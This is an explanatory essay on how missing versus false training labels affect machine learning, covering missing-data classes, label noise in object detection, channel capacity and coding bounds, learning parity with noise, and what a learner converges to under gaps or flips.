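# Missing and false training signals, and what each teaches a model

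## What is the difference between a missing training signal and a false one?

Training a machine-learning model means adjusting the parameters of a mathematical function until it fits a collection of recorded examples. A training signal is anything in that collection that the model has to match, such as a label on a photograph, a passage of text, a person's choice between two answers, or a numerical reward. A signal is missing if it is absent from the collection, perhaps because a labeller skipped an item or a filter threw a record away. It is false if it is present but wrong, perhaps because a labeller made a mistake or a test passed a program that does not work. Statisticians have worked on missing data since at least the 1970s and learning theorists on false labels since the 1980s, mostly separately.

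In supervised learning, the trainer supplies inputs paired with labels, and the model learns to predict the label from the input. The first stage of training a language model works in much the same way, except that the labels come from the text itself, as the model predicts each word from the words before it. In preference learning, people compare two answers and record which is better. The trainer often fits a separate reward model to these choices, which can then score answers nobody has compared. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an answer or takes an action, and a person, a reward model or a checking program (a verifier) returns a reward. Training then makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. A supervised learner gets the same labels whatever it predicts, but a reinforcement learner's behaviour determines which answers are scored, so it can run into faults in the signal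 or drift towards them.

### The target and the observation process

Suppose a trainer wants a model that can tell whether a patch, a proposed change to a program's code, works. The target is the function that assigns the true answer to every patch, but the trainer has no direct access to it. Instead, reviewers read the patch, a test suite runs, someone enters a mark in a spreadsheet, and a script discards files it cannot parse. Everything between the true answer and the recorded signal is the observation process.

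*Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) applies this distinction to the measurement of error. The survey calls the source of labelled examples an "oracle", which is honest if it always returns the true label and faulty if it may not. A model's risk is the probability that its prediction differs from the true label, and its disagreement rate is the probability that its prediction differs from the label the oracle returns. The two are equal when the oracle is honest but can differ when it is faulty, and a trainer who has only the recorded labels can measure only the disagreement rate.

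Training reduces the disagreement between a model's predictions and the recorded marks, so a model that fits its data well may have learned either the target or the observation process. A model of the target predicts whether a patch works, while a model of the observation process predicts what the reviewers would write about it, including their mistakes. The two give the same answer on most patches, so a good score on the recorded marks is weak evidence about which one training has produced.

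### A thousand patches

Suppose reviewers have to mark each of 1,000 patches "works" or "fails". One version of the resulting dataset has 800 correct marks and 200 blanks. The other has 800 correct marks and 200 wrong ones.

The blanks are erasures, meaning that the signal is absent and the learner can tell that it is. The wrong marks are corruptions, meaning that the signal is present but false, and nothing distinguishes it from a true one. A learner with the blanks can fit the 800 marks it has and leave out the other patches. With the wrong marks, even a trainer who knows that exactly 200 are false does not know which. A model that judged every patch correctly would agree with every mark in the version with blanks but contradict 200 marks in the corrupted version. A model that had memorised the corrupted marks would contradict none of them and be wrong about 200 patches. Coding theory shows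 that errors are much harder to correct when their locations are unknown.

A missing value counts as an erasure only if a visible marker shows where it was, and datasets easily lose such markers. *Binary Deletion Channel Capacity to Within One Hundredth of a Bit* (Papailiopoulos, 2026) gives the example of a short message, 101100, that loses its second and fifth bits in transmission. If the channel erases them, the receiver gets 1?11?0. If the channel deletes them, the receiver gets 1110 and cannot tell which positions the surviving bits came from. *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) describes a similar problem in a statistical record that should hold the values 10, 3, 4 and 2 but is missing the 3. The remaining numbers mean little without a list of which entries are present. A blank beside patch 417 is an erasure. If a script instead drops patch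 417 from the file, the learner has no sign that the patch existed, and the remaining patches can look like the whole population.

### How marks go wrong

The simplest faulty reviewer gets one mark in five wrong, regardless of the patch. People make errors like these whenever they label in bulk, and *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) suggests these are probably the easy ones to fix.

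Often the chance of an error depends on the true answer. Suppose 500 of the patches work and 500 do not, and a hurried reviewer passes 30% of the broken ones and rejects 10% of the working ones. That makes 150 false positives (a "works" on a broken patch) and 50 false negatives (a "fails" on a working one), again 200 wrong marks in total. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) traces such errors in crowdsourced image labels to classes that resemble one another. If the two error rates add up to less than one, as they do here, the marks still carry some information about the truth. Such errors still count as random because, given the true answer, nothing else about the patch (its length, author or style) helps predict whether the mark is wrong.

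Errors are systematic when they depend on features of the input or the output. If reviewers approve any patch with a long and confident description, a model can predict their wrong marks from the description. Hard cases also produce systematic errors, even when everyone is careful. Medical images are the usual example, since harder images are misdiagnosed more often. Because a model can learn when systematic errors occur, they affect much more directly than random errors whether it learns what reviewers approve or which patches are correct.

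An adversary chooses errors for their effect. Diochnos separates adversarial noise, in which chance decides which labels the adversary may touch, from poisoning, in which the adversary picks the examples up to some budget. The ability to pick examples matters more than malice. One kind of learner searches a finite list of rules, one of them true, for the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels. Adversarial noise harms this learner no more than random label flips at the same rate, because the adversary can only flip a label or leave it correct. In a worked example of poisoning, the adversary raises such a learner's true error to a chosen level by flipping labels on slightly more than half that share of the examples. A 10% error requires flipping a little over 5% of the labels. The adversary concentrates the flips in one region, where flipping just over half the labels reverses the learned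 answer throughout.

### How marks go missing

Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, asked when an analyst may ignore the process that caused gaps in the data. Textbooks now sort gaps into three classes and credit the classification to him, although Seaman and colleagues point out that the term "missing completely at random" does not appear in the 1976 paper.

Marks are missing completely at random if every mark was equally likely to be lost, as when a disk fault wipes 200 records. They are missing at random if, among cases that look the same to the learner, the chance of a gap doesn't depend on the hidden answer. For example, reviewers might skip long patches but leave working and broken patches of equal length unmarked equally often. Marks are missing not at random if the chance of a gap depends on the hidden answer even among cases that look the same to the learner. Reviewers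 who dislike reporting failure might leave the space blank when a patch fails, and the remaining 800 marks would then make the patches look better than they are.

*Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, a textbook section by Stef van Buuren, describes missing completely at random as a convenient but often unrealistic assumption, and missing at random as the usual starting point for modern methods. Gaps that depend on the hidden answer are harder to handle. The analyst can look for more data on what caused them or check how much the conclusions change under different assumptions. But an erasure shows where the signal is missing and not why, so the analyst may not recognise the problem.

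Researchers on label noise borrowed Rubin's names but gave them confusingly different meanings. Frénay and Kabán (2014), in *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise*, call noise "at random" when it depends only on the true label, and "not at random" when it also depends on the input. If *x* is the patch and *y* is the true answer, the two uses of "at random" are nearly opposite, because gaps that are missing at random may depend on *x* but not, given *x*, on *y*, while noise at random may depend on *y* but not, given *y*, on *x*. Diochnos uses the names differently again, counting input-dependent errors as "at random" and reserving "not at random" for adversaries. Stating what the fault depends on is safer than relying on the names.

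### Gaps that enter training as false labels

Real datasets usually mix blanks with wrong marks. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study by the AI evaluation organisation METR, is a close counterpart to the thousand patches. Four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches from a benchmark that normally grades patches with automated tests, along with 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human patches, so two rounds of roughly the same review process disagreed on about a third of them. Some of that disagreement may come from the set-up, since the maintainers had no live tests to run, and some from matters of style, which have little to do with whether a patch works.

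METR's data also had gaps, because maintainers never saw most of the patches that failed the automated tests. METR recorded those patches as rejected. This was probably harmless, since maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found valid work that the tests had rejected on only one issue. METR was measuring models, not training them, but a trainer who labeled patches this way would give the model 'fails' for patches that no reviewer had read.

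In object detection, a missing signal can become a false one. A detector learns to locate and name the objects in an image from boxes that human annotators have drawn around them. In a crowded street scene, the annotators will miss someone, leaving a gap in the record. But the standard loss, the penalty that training minimises, counts every region without a box as background, as Yang, Liang and Carin (2020) explain in *Object Detection as a Positive-Unlabeled Problem*. The detector is therefore trained to treat the overlooked pedestrian as background. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a survey, notes that this amounts to one-sided label noise, in which objects can be labelled as background but not the reverse. The field's terminology obscures the change from a missing signal to a false one. Ghiassi, Birke and Chen (2023), in *Multi Label Loss Correction against Missing and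 Corrupted Labels*, use "missing label" as another name for a false negative, although a false negative gives the learner a definite and wrong answer. The problem persists, and *Towards Sparsely Annotated Open-World Object Detection* (2026) still describes detectors as treating unlabelled objects as background.

Missing boxes are also common. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had annotators go over four standard datasets again. In the validation images of COCO, a set of everyday photographs, they found 51,487 objects where the original annotation had 36,781. They counted 16,219 missing boxes and only 254 boxes with the wrong class. Some of the extra objects reflect different labelling conventions. KITTI, a set of street scenes, has "don't care" regions that the original annotators deliberately left unlabelled and flagged, which makes them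 proper erasures. Many of the other missing objects are tiny. When the researchers counted only objects at least 40 pixels tall on which annotators largely agreed, the missing boxes on COCO fell to 2,685, compared with 98 wrong classes and 3,497 badly placed boxes.

The makers of a dataset can keep its gaps visible by recording what the annotators checked. *LVIS* (2019) lists, for each category of object, the images in which annotators marked every instance and the images in which they confirmed there was none. It doesn't score detections in that category on any other image. *Probabilistic two-stage detection* (2021) reports that treating all unannotated objects as negatives makes a detector too pessimistic, so it ignores rare classes, while training only on the annotated images doesn't teach it enough about background. As a compromise, the paper applies the loss on each image to a sample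 of 50 categories.

Yang and colleagues ran the experiment that best isolates the difference between missing and false signals. They removed a share of the annotations from two datasets in two ways. In one version, they deleted individual boxes but kept every image, which falsely labelled the objects in those boxes as background. In the other, they removed whole images along with their boxes, which left fewer images but added no false labels. With equal numbers of annotated objects, the detector trained on fully annotated images did better, despite seeing fewer images. They then trained on the images with missing boxes using a different loss, which treats regions without boxes as a mixture of objects and background. It first penalises the detector as if all these regions were background, then subtracts the part of the penalty that unannotated objects would account for, calculated from the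 annotated objects and a running estimate of how many regions contain an object. This recovered some of the lost accuracy, but training on fully annotated images still worked better.

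## How much does a false label cost compared with a missing one?

Yang and colleagues' experiment with object detectors covers two datasets and gives no general ratio between the harm from false labels and the harm from missing ones. Information theory gives one if the errors are random, but the ratio depends on what is measured. For a code that has to survive the worst possible damage, one false symbol is as harmful as two missing ones. A false label reduces the information that reaches a learner by at least as much as three missing ones, at any error rate up to 25%. The difference in computing time can be far larger, and at least one kind of rule seems easy to learn when labels are missing but infeasible to learn when they are false.

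### Channel capacity

Engineers describe a telephone line or a disk as a channel, which takes in a symbol and puts out a possibly damaged one. An observation process is also a channel, which takes in the true label and puts out the recorded mark. A binary erasure channel takes in one bit (here "works" or "fails"), replaces it with a question mark with probability ε, and otherwise passes it on correctly. A binary symmetric channel flips the bit with probability δ, and nothing in its output shows whether the bit was flipped.

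The capacity of a channel is the number of bits per symbol that a sender can get through it almost without error, using long messages and the best possible encoding. The erasure channel has capacity 1 − ε. The symmetric channel has capacity 1 − h(δ), where

h(δ) = −δ log₂ δ − (1 − δ) log₂(1 − δ)

is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether a given symbol is false. With 10% erasures, 0.9 bits per symbol get through, and with 10% flips only 0.53. At 20% the figures are 0.8 and 0.28. At 50% the erasure channel still carries half a bit per symbol, while the symmetric channel carries nothing, because its output is a coin toss.

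A false label loses more information than a missing one because nothing marks which labels are false. Suppose 200 of 1,000 binary labels are false. Anyone with a list of the 200 could flip them back and recover all 1,000 bits. Specifying that list takes about 717 bits, so without it the labels carry only about 280 bits. If the 200 labels were missing instead, their positions would be known and 800 bits would remain. The loss per false label is especially large when false labels are rare. At a 1% error rate, the binary entropy h(δ) is about 0.08 bits per label, so each false label loses as much information as eight missing ones.

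Channel capacity is the right measure when a sender can encode a message to protect it. Nobody encodes the labels in a training set, because the trainer doesn't choose which patches work. A measure for training data has to cover any relationship between the labels and what the learner is trying to find out.

### The erasure equivalent of a flip

Suppose a learner wants to know *U* (for example, which of several rules decides whether a patch works), the true label is *X*, and the recorded label is *Y*. The mutual information I(U;X) is the average number of bits by which seeing *X* reduces uncertainty about *U*. Since *Y* depends on *U* only through *X*, the recorded label can't carry more information about *U* than the true one. The contraction coefficient η of the channel from *X* to *Y* is the largest share of this information that *Y* can keep, which is the largest possible value of I(U;Y)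 / I(U;X) over every choice of *U*.

For erasures, the surviving share is always exactly 1 − ε, because a label either arrives intact or gives the learner no information. For flips, η = (1 − 2δ)². Polyanskiy and Wu (2015), in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*, showed that a channel with coefficient η never delivers more information about any *U* than an erasure channel that erases with probability 1 − η. The comparison also holds for many labels at once, if each passes through the channel independently. Informally, a learner can infer no more from *n* damaged labels than from about ηn of the clean ones.

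A set of 1,000 labels with 200 flipped carries at most about as much information as 360 clean labels, because a 20% flip rate multiplies the effective sample size by at most (1 − 2 × 0.2)² = 0.36. If 200 labels are missing instead, 800 clean ones remain.

| Share of labels affected | Capacity with blanks (bits per label) | Capacity with flips (bits per label) | Clean labels left from 1,000, with blanks | Most that 1,000 can be worth, with flips |
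|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.53 | 900 | 640 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.28 | 800 | 360 |
| 30% | 0.70 | 0.12 | 700 | 160 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 600 | 40 |

If a fraction δ of labels are flipped, the share lost to flips is 1 − (1 − 2δ)² = 4δ(1 − δ). Each flipped label therefore does at least as much harm as 4(1 − δ) missing labels. That is 3.2 missing labels at a 20% flip rate, 3.6 at 10%, and nearly 4 when flips are very rare.

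A simple poll shows where the square comes from. Suppose a trainer only wants to estimate the share of patches that work, and the true share is about half. With 1,000 clean labels, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points. If the channel flips 20% of the labels, each one-point change in the true share moves the recorded share by only 0.6 points, but the sampling error of the recorded share is still 1.6 points. The error in the estimated true share is therefore 1.6 / 0.6, or about 2.6 points. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so 1,000 × 0.6², or 360, clean labels would give the same error.

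The flipped labels are worth at most 360 clean ones, and often fewer. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 patches work. The channel then marks 180 working patches and 80 broken ones as failures, so most of the recorded failures are false. These labels are worth only about 168 clean ones for estimating the share of working patches, while the set with 20% blanks is still worth 800. Flipped labels also fall below the 360 maximum when each clean label carries a full bit about *U*. In that case, the share of information that survives is the channel's capacity, 0.28.

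*Partial orders and contraction for BISO channels* (Hirche and Shaya, 2025) groups all channels that take in one bit and treat its two values symmetrically by their contraction coefficient. Within each group, the erasure channel is the least noisy and the flip channel the most noisy, where "less noisy" means delivering at least as much information about every possible *U*. So 64% erasures are still better than 20% flips, even though the two channels have the same contraction coefficient.

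Real reviewers rarely make both kinds of error at the same rate. The hurried reviewer of the previous section passed 30% of broken patches and rejected 10% of working ones. Hirche and Shaya's general formula for channels with a one-bit input gives a coefficient of about 0.385 for this reviewer. The reviewer's 1,000 marks are therefore worth at most 385 clean ones, slightly more than if the error rate were 20% in both directions.

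### Comparing other kinds of damage

The labels that trainers buy can be damaged in more ways than being missing or flipped. In *A Theory of Learning with Corrupted Labels*, van Rooyen and Williamson (2018) built a framework for ranking any kinds of damaged label, to help people decide which data to pay for. They describe the damage as a table that gives the probability of each possible recorded label for each true label. From this table they calculate a number called clarity, which runs from 0, when the recorded labels are unrelated to the true ones, to 1, when one could reconstruct every true label.

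Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two hypotheses assign to the same event. Clarity is the largest share of this difference that can survive damage to the labels. If the smallest error achievable with *n* clean labels is at least C/√n, for some constant C, then with damaged labels it is at least C/√(clarity × n). Random damage therefore changes only the constant, not the rate of learning. A trainer whose labels are flipped at a given rate needs the same multiple of the data at every scale, but this multiple grows without limit as the flip rate approaches one half.

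*Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015), an earlier version of the work, gives the factor for several common cases. When some labels are missing, it is the share that are present. For labels with two classes, it is one minus the sum of the two error rates, provided that sum is less than one. This is known in diagnostic testing as Youden's J. If both error rates are σ, the factor is 1 − 2σ. With three classes and errors spread evenly over the two wrong ones, it is 1 − 1.5σ, so a 20% error rate gives 0.7, compared with 0.6 for two classes. A partial label is a short list of candidates that always includes the true class. If each wrong class gets onto the list with probability σ, the factor is 1 − σ, the same as when labels are missing at that rate.

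Damage in successive steps multiplies. If a reviewer gets 20% of marks wrong and a clerk then miscopies 20% of the reviewer's marks, 32% of the final marks are wrong, because miscopying turns some of the reviewer's errors back into correct answers. Each step has a factor of 0.6, so the combined factor is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Squaring that gives a contraction coefficient of about 0.13, so a thousand such marks are worth at most 130 clean ones. If each step had instead erased 20% of the marks it received, 640 clean ones would be left.

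Cleaning up one step of a larger process doesn't always help. *Comparison of Channels* (Makur and Polyanskiy, 2016) gives a counterexample with a logic gate that outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 0. One input carries the signal, and the other comes over a noisy line from a source stuck at 1. The signal gets through only when noise flips that 1 to a 0. Repairing the line would make the output always 0, which would cut off the signal completely.

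For symmetric flips at rate σ, van Rooyen and Williamson's factor is 1 − 2σ and Polyanskiy and Wu's is (1 − 2σ)². Both give valid limits. At a 20% flip rate, 1,000 labels carry at most as much information as 600 clean labels by the first factor, and 360 by the second. The limit of 600 has a direct proof. If you blank out 400 of 1,000 clean labels at random and fill each blank by tossing a coin, about half the guesses will be wrong, which produces the same kind of data as flipping 20% of the labels. The flipped set can therefore be made from the 600 remaining labels, so it can't contain more information than they do. Information theorists call the flip channel a degraded version of the erasure channel. As Makur and Polyanskiy explain, a degraded channel never delivers more information than the original, but a channel can also deliver less without being degraded. The 360 clean labels carry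 at least as much information as the flipped set, even though nobody could make the flipped set from them and 640 blanks.

The looser factor comes from how total variation is added up. Van Rooyen and Williamson get from one label to *n* by adding the distances for single labels, which exaggerates how fast evidence builds. For example, a fair coin and one that lands heads 51% of the time differ by 0.01 in total variation. Over 100 tosses the sum reaches 1, which would mean the coins could be told apart perfectly, but 100 tosses barely help to distinguish them. Polyanskiy and Wu's coefficient also describes how much the Kullback–Leibler divergence shrinks. This divergence adds exactly across independent labels, and for small differences it grows with the square of the difference. If flips shrink a small difference to 0.6 of its size, the divergence falls to about 0.36 of its original value.

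Van Rooyen and Williamson wanted a single factor that would hold for the whole family of such measures, so it had to fit the least favourable member. They also left a gap between their lower and upper limits on the error. In the worst case, symmetric flips raise the lower limit by a factor of 1/√(1 − 2σ) and the upper limit, which they get by correcting the training loss for the known error rate, by 1/(1 − 2σ). They did not know which limit was too loose. For symmetric flips, the squared coefficient suggests that it was the lower one, since replacing 1 − 2σ with (1 − 2σ)² under the square root gives 1/(1 − 2σ), the same factor as for the upper limit.

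The choice of factor affects what a buyer should pay for labels. Van Rooyen and Williamson recommend spending first on the labels with the highest clarity per unit of cost. Suppose one supplier leaves 20% of labels blank and another gets 20% wrong. The supplier with errors is the better buy if its price is below 75% of the other's when the buyer compares them by clarity, or below 45% when the buyer uses the squared coefficient.

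### The worst case

A guarantee must cover the worst case, which average information doesn't measure. Coding theorists ask how much damage a message can suffer, in the worst positions, before the receiver may misread it. A code is a list of permitted words of equal length, and the distance between two words is the number of positions in which they differ. A code's minimum distance *d* is the smallest distance between any two of its words.

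In a code with minimum distance *d*, any two permitted words differ in at least *d* positions. The code can repair any *d* − 1 erasures because only one permitted word can match the surviving symbols. If two matched, they would differ only in the erased positions, and there are fewer than *d* of those.

A code can repair only about half as many false symbols as missing ones. If *t* symbols are false, the received word is at distance *t* from the word the sender chose. Any other permitted word that was as close or closer would be at most 2*t* from the sender's word. That is impossible when 2*t* is smaller than *d*, the minimum distance between permitted words, so the receiver can pick the nearest permitted word and be right. When 2*t* is *d* or more, the guarantee fails. Suppose two permitted words are exactly *d* apart, and half of the symbols in which they differ (rounding up if *d* is odd)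 are changed in the first word to match the second. The result is at least as close to the second word as to the first.

For a mixture of *e* erasures and *t* errors, strike out the erased positions from every permitted word. The shortened words still differ from one another in at least d − e places, so the receiver can repair the errors if 2t is less than d − e. In other words, repair is certain when

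2 × errors + erasures < d.

Beyond that limit, the same construction as before gives a pattern of damage that the code cannot correct. One error uses up as much of the code's protection as two erasures, because a false symbol removes support for the right word and also adds support for a wrong one.

Asking five reviewers whether the same patch works is a five-fold repetition code. The two valid words are 11111 for a patch that works and 00000 for one that fails, so the minimum distance is 5. Each wrong mark uses up 2 units of that distance, and each blank uses up 1. If four reviewers leave a blank, the remaining mark still decides the verdict. Two wrong marks on a working patch, as in 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, still leave a majority of ones, but three produce a wrong verdict with no warning. One wrong mark and two blanks use up 4 units and leave a correct majority of two to one. One wrong mark and three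 blanks use up all 5, and the reviewers are tied.

When labels are missing or false at random, the gap between the two is wider than two to one. If five reviewers each independently skip a patch 20% of the time, all five skip it about once in 3,000 patches. If each is instead wrong 20% of the time, the majority is wrong on 5.8% of patches. It would take 27 of these error-prone reviewers for the majority to be wrong as rarely as all five reviewers skip the same patch.

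The rule also applies to a learner that chooses among hypotheses. Each hypothesis assigns a list of labels to the training inputs, and the lists together form a code. If the true hypothesis differs from every rival on at least 50 examples, it remains the only perfect fit after any 49 labels are removed, but flipping 25 well-chosen labels can produce a tie. This is the same factor of two as in Diochnos's poisoning example.

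### When the information is there but hard to extract

Van Rooyen and Williamson's framework does not account for computing time. A set of labels can contain enough information to identify the right rule even when there is no practical way to find it. The standard example is a parity function, which takes a string of *n* bits as input. The label is 1 if a secret subset of the positions contains an odd number of ones, and 0 if the number is even.

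With clean labels, parity is easy to learn. Let the unknown sᵢ be 1 if the secret includes position *i* and 0 otherwise. Each labelled example then gives an equation in s₁, …, sₙ, using arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. A learner can solve these equations by Gaussian elimination, which adds equations together to remove one unknown at a time. With *m* equations this takes time proportional to mn², as *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026) notes. Missing labels hardly matter, because the learner can drop the equations that have no right-hand side and collect a few more. For 1,000 unknowns with 10% of labels missing, about 1,120 examples are enough.

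False labels make the method fail. Suppose three examples give s₁ + s₂ = 1, s₂ + s₃ = 1 and s₃ = 1. The solution is s₁ = 1, s₂ = 0, s₃ = 1. If the last label is wrongly recorded as 0, the solution becomes s₁ = 0, s₂ = 1, s₃ = 0, and all three values are wrong. In larger problems, elimination adds many equations together, any of which may be false. When 10% of labels are false, the sum of 20 labels is right only 50.6% of the time. A learner could instead pick 1,000 equations at random, but the chance that all of them are true is about 1 in 10⁴⁶.

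With 10% of labels flipped, about 1,900 examples would in principle be enough to identify a parity function's 1,000-bit secret, for a learner able to test all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates. So few are enough because any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. The same property makes the search hard, because a candidate with 999 of the 1,000 bits right fits the data no better than a random guess, and the learner can't tell that it is close.

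Researchers call this problem learning parity with noise. They believe that no algorithm can solve it in polynomial time at a constant noise rate, meaning that the work would have to grow faster than any fixed power of *n*. No one has proved this, but researchers still build on it. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) uses it to show that another learning problem is hard.

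The best known algorithms are only slightly faster than exponential. The main one, published by Blum, Kalai and Wasserman in 2003, sorts the equations into buckets by a block of their input bits, then adds pairs from the same bucket so that the block cancels. After several rounds, each remaining equation contains very few unknowns. But each is now a sum of many labels and is right barely more than half the time, so the algorithm needs an enormous number of them for a reliable majority vote. *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time* (2026) gives the number of equations required as 2^O(n/log n), with a similar running time. A later method by Lyubashevsky needs only slightly more than *n* equations, because it combines them into a huge number of synthetic ones, but it takes longer, 2^O(n/log log n).

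Very low noise makes the problem easier. *A Short Note on Algorithms For The Noisy k-XOR Problem* (Bangachev, 2026) surveys a version in which each equation involves only a few unknowns, and the task is to tell noisy parity labels from coin tosses. If the error rate is below about 1/n, Gaussian elimination still works, because even a sum of *n* labels is probably free of errors. At higher rates the known algorithms need more equations. Bangachev shows that an efficient algorithm exists for more combinations of noise and sample size than previously known. With four unknowns per equation and an error rate of n^−0.8, for example, the number of equations needed falls from about n^1.6 to n^1.4. Which combinations are truly hard remains an open question.

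Several results from the autumn of 2026 address related problems. *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems* gives the first subexponential algorithm for refutation, which *Expanding Codes with Polynomial Stretch* (2026) defines as certifying that every possible secret violates nearly half of the equations. Kowal (2026), in *30-letnia hipoteza do kosza?*, reported OpenAI's October announcement that an AI system had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that certain computational problems take exponential time. Researchers have used the hypothesis as a benchmark for hardness for almost three decades. Smart (2026), in *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors*, had ChatGPT apply OpenAI's work to a family of noisy equations over larger numbers. The attack assumes a theorem from that work and is subexponential under certain conditions, but it is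 not practical. Anthropic's AI-generated results on lattice-based encryption, which also relies on noisy equations, pose no immediate threat either. According to Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, three of the four papers support the encryption's security.

None of these results supplies a polynomial-time algorithm for learning parity when a constant share of the labels is false. Disproving the Exponential Time Hypothesis would not by itself supply one either, because Blum, Kalai and Wasserman had already shown that the problem can be solved in subexponential time. So the contrast between missing and false labels still stands for parity. Most rules that people want a model to learn are easier to learn despite false labels, because a model that has found part of a typical rule already predicts better than chance and can improve from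 there.

### Errors that are not independent

All these exchange rates assume that each label goes wrong independently, at a rate that doesn't depend on the input. The figure of 800 for blanks likewise assumes that reviewers are equally likely to skip working and broken patches. Van Rooyen and Williamson also assume that the learner knows the error rate. Not knowing it can only make things worse, so 360 is still an upper limit. In an extreme case, if the learner knows only that the rate is either 20% or 80%, it can't tell a rule from its exact opposite, however many labels it has. A small set of trusted labels would resolve the doubt.

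False labels can do more or less harm when the errors are not independent. Suppose all five reviewers are misled by the same confident descriptions and are wrong on the same 20% of patches. Their majority is then wrong on 20% of patches, instead of the 5.8% expected from independent errors, and five marks are no more accurate than one. Suppose instead that the trainer finds out that the 200 false marks all came from a form on which the "works" and "fails" boxes were swapped. The trainer can flip those marks back, and all 1,000 labels are then correct. If the marks aren't corrected and something in the input shows which form the reviewer used, a model may learn the true rule with the answers reversed for that form. That rule fits the data best, so more labels of the same kind will only reinforce it.

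## What function does a learner settle on when data are unlimited?

Collecting more labels can make up for lost information, but it cannot remove a bias that all the labels share. With unlimited labels, any remaining fault in the learned function comes from the observation process or the learner's own limits. Some kinds of damage to the training signal then do no lasting harm, while others still leave the model with a different function.

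Let *x* stand for the features of a patch that are given to the model, and let p(x) be the probability that a patch with those features works. This probability often lies strictly between 0 and 1, because patches with the same features may differ in other ways that matter. Suppose a share q(x) of the recorded marks at *x* are "works", and the model predicts *s*. Its average squared error is (s − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when s = q. The logarithmic loss, the usual choice for classifiers, is also smallest there. A model flexible enough to represent any function therefore converges to q(x). It learns the target if q(x) equals p(x), and it still makes the right yes-or-no decisions if q(x) and p(x) fall on the same side of one half.

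### Gaps

Suppose reviewers record a mark for a share r₁ of the working patches at *x* and a share r₀ of the broken ones, and the learner drops the blanks. Marks of "works" then arrive at the rate r₁p and marks of "fails" at the rate r₀(1 − p), which gives

q = r₁p / (r₁p + r₀(1 − p)).

The effect is easier to see in the odds, the ratio of "works" to "fails":

q / (1 − q) = (r₁ / r₀) × p / (1 − p).

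If marks are missing at random, r₁ and r₀ are equal at each *x*, so their ratio is 1 and q(x) = p(x). This holds even when the rates are very low. If reviewers read only one long patch in a hundred, but pick it without regard to whether it works, the learner still converges to the right probability for long patches.

The formula is undefined where both rates are zero. If reviewers never open a patch of more than 500 lines, no amount of data from shorter patches determines p(x) for the longer ones. A logistic regression will extend the trend it fitted to the shorter patches, while a nearest-neighbour rule will copy the verdicts on the longest patches that have marks. The data give no reason to prefer either prediction, so what is predicted for longer patches depends on the choice of learner.

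Uneven gaps in the marks also change what a model learns if it is too simple to represent p(x), even when the marks are missing at random. Suppose short patches work 90% of the time and long ones 30%, with equal numbers of each, and the model ignores length. With complete marks it settles on 0.6. If reviewers skip 80% of the long patches, it settles on 0.8, because short patches now make up five-sixths of the marks. *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (Hand, 2006) argues that in many, perhaps most, real problems, the training examples are similarly not a random draw from the population on which people will use the classifier.

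Gaps that depend on the answer are worse, because they change q(x) even where data are plentiful. For example, if patches of some kind work 30% of the time, and reviewers record 90% of the working ones but only 30% of the broken ones, the odds that a recorded patch works are 9 to 7 instead of 3 to 7, and the learner converges to 0.56. At these recording rates, a learner that approves patches it rates above 50% will approve any patch whose true chance of working is above 25%. The learner still ranks patches correctly if the ratio of the recording rates, r₁/r₀, is the same for every *x*, but it may not if the ratio varies with *x*.

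This learner threw the blanks away, but they carry information. Write *u* for the share of all patches at *x* with a recorded "works" and *v* for the share with a recorded "fails". Since u = r₁p and v = r₀(1 − p), it follows that

u / r₁ + v / r₀ = 1.

If r₁ and r₀ are the same for every kind of patch, two kinds that differ in p(x) are enough to solve for both. In the example, u = 0.27 and v = 0.21. If another kind of patch works 80% of the time, with u = 0.72 and v = 0.06, the two equations have one solution, r₁ = 0.9 and r₀ = 0.3, and the learner can then recover p(x) everywhere. It needs a record of how many patches reviewers skipped, but it doesn't need to be told how often they hide failures. A script that deletes unmarked patches from the file destroys that record.

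If the recording rates also vary with *x*, the method fails because there are three unknowns at each *x* and only two measured shares. The share of blanks still limits how wrong an estimate of p(x) can be. In the example, 52% of patches have no mark. If all of those are broken, p(x) is 0.27, and if all of them work, it is 0.79. The true value lies between these two, and the learner can calculate the width of that range from the data.

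### Flips

Let *a* be the false-positive rate and *b* the false-negative rate at *x*. A recorded "works" comes either from a working patch that escaped a false negative or from a broken one that received a false positive. As Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, set out for rates that may vary with *x*, this gives

q = (1 − b)p + a(1 − p) = a + J × p,

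where J = 1 − a − b is Youden's J. Flips compress the whole range of probabilities into the interval from *a* to 1 − b. (The same formula describes the average reward from a verifier that makes random errors.)

Symmetric flips at a rate of 20% turn a probability of 0.3 into 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.38. The learner is less confident than it should be, but it still rejects the patch. Symmetric flips move every probability towards one half but never past it, so the learner's decisions stay the same as long as the flip rate is below 50%. One-sided flips can move a probability past one half. If reviewers pass 40% of broken patches and never reject a working one, 0.3 becomes 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58, and the learner approves the patch. In general, the learner approves a patch when p(x) exceeds (½ − a) / J, which is one in six here.

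| What happens to the marks | What p = 0.3 becomes | True probability above which the learner approves |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps, equally likely for working and broken patches | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Gaps, with 90% of working and 30% of broken patches marked | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| 20% flips in both directions | 0.38 | 0.50 |
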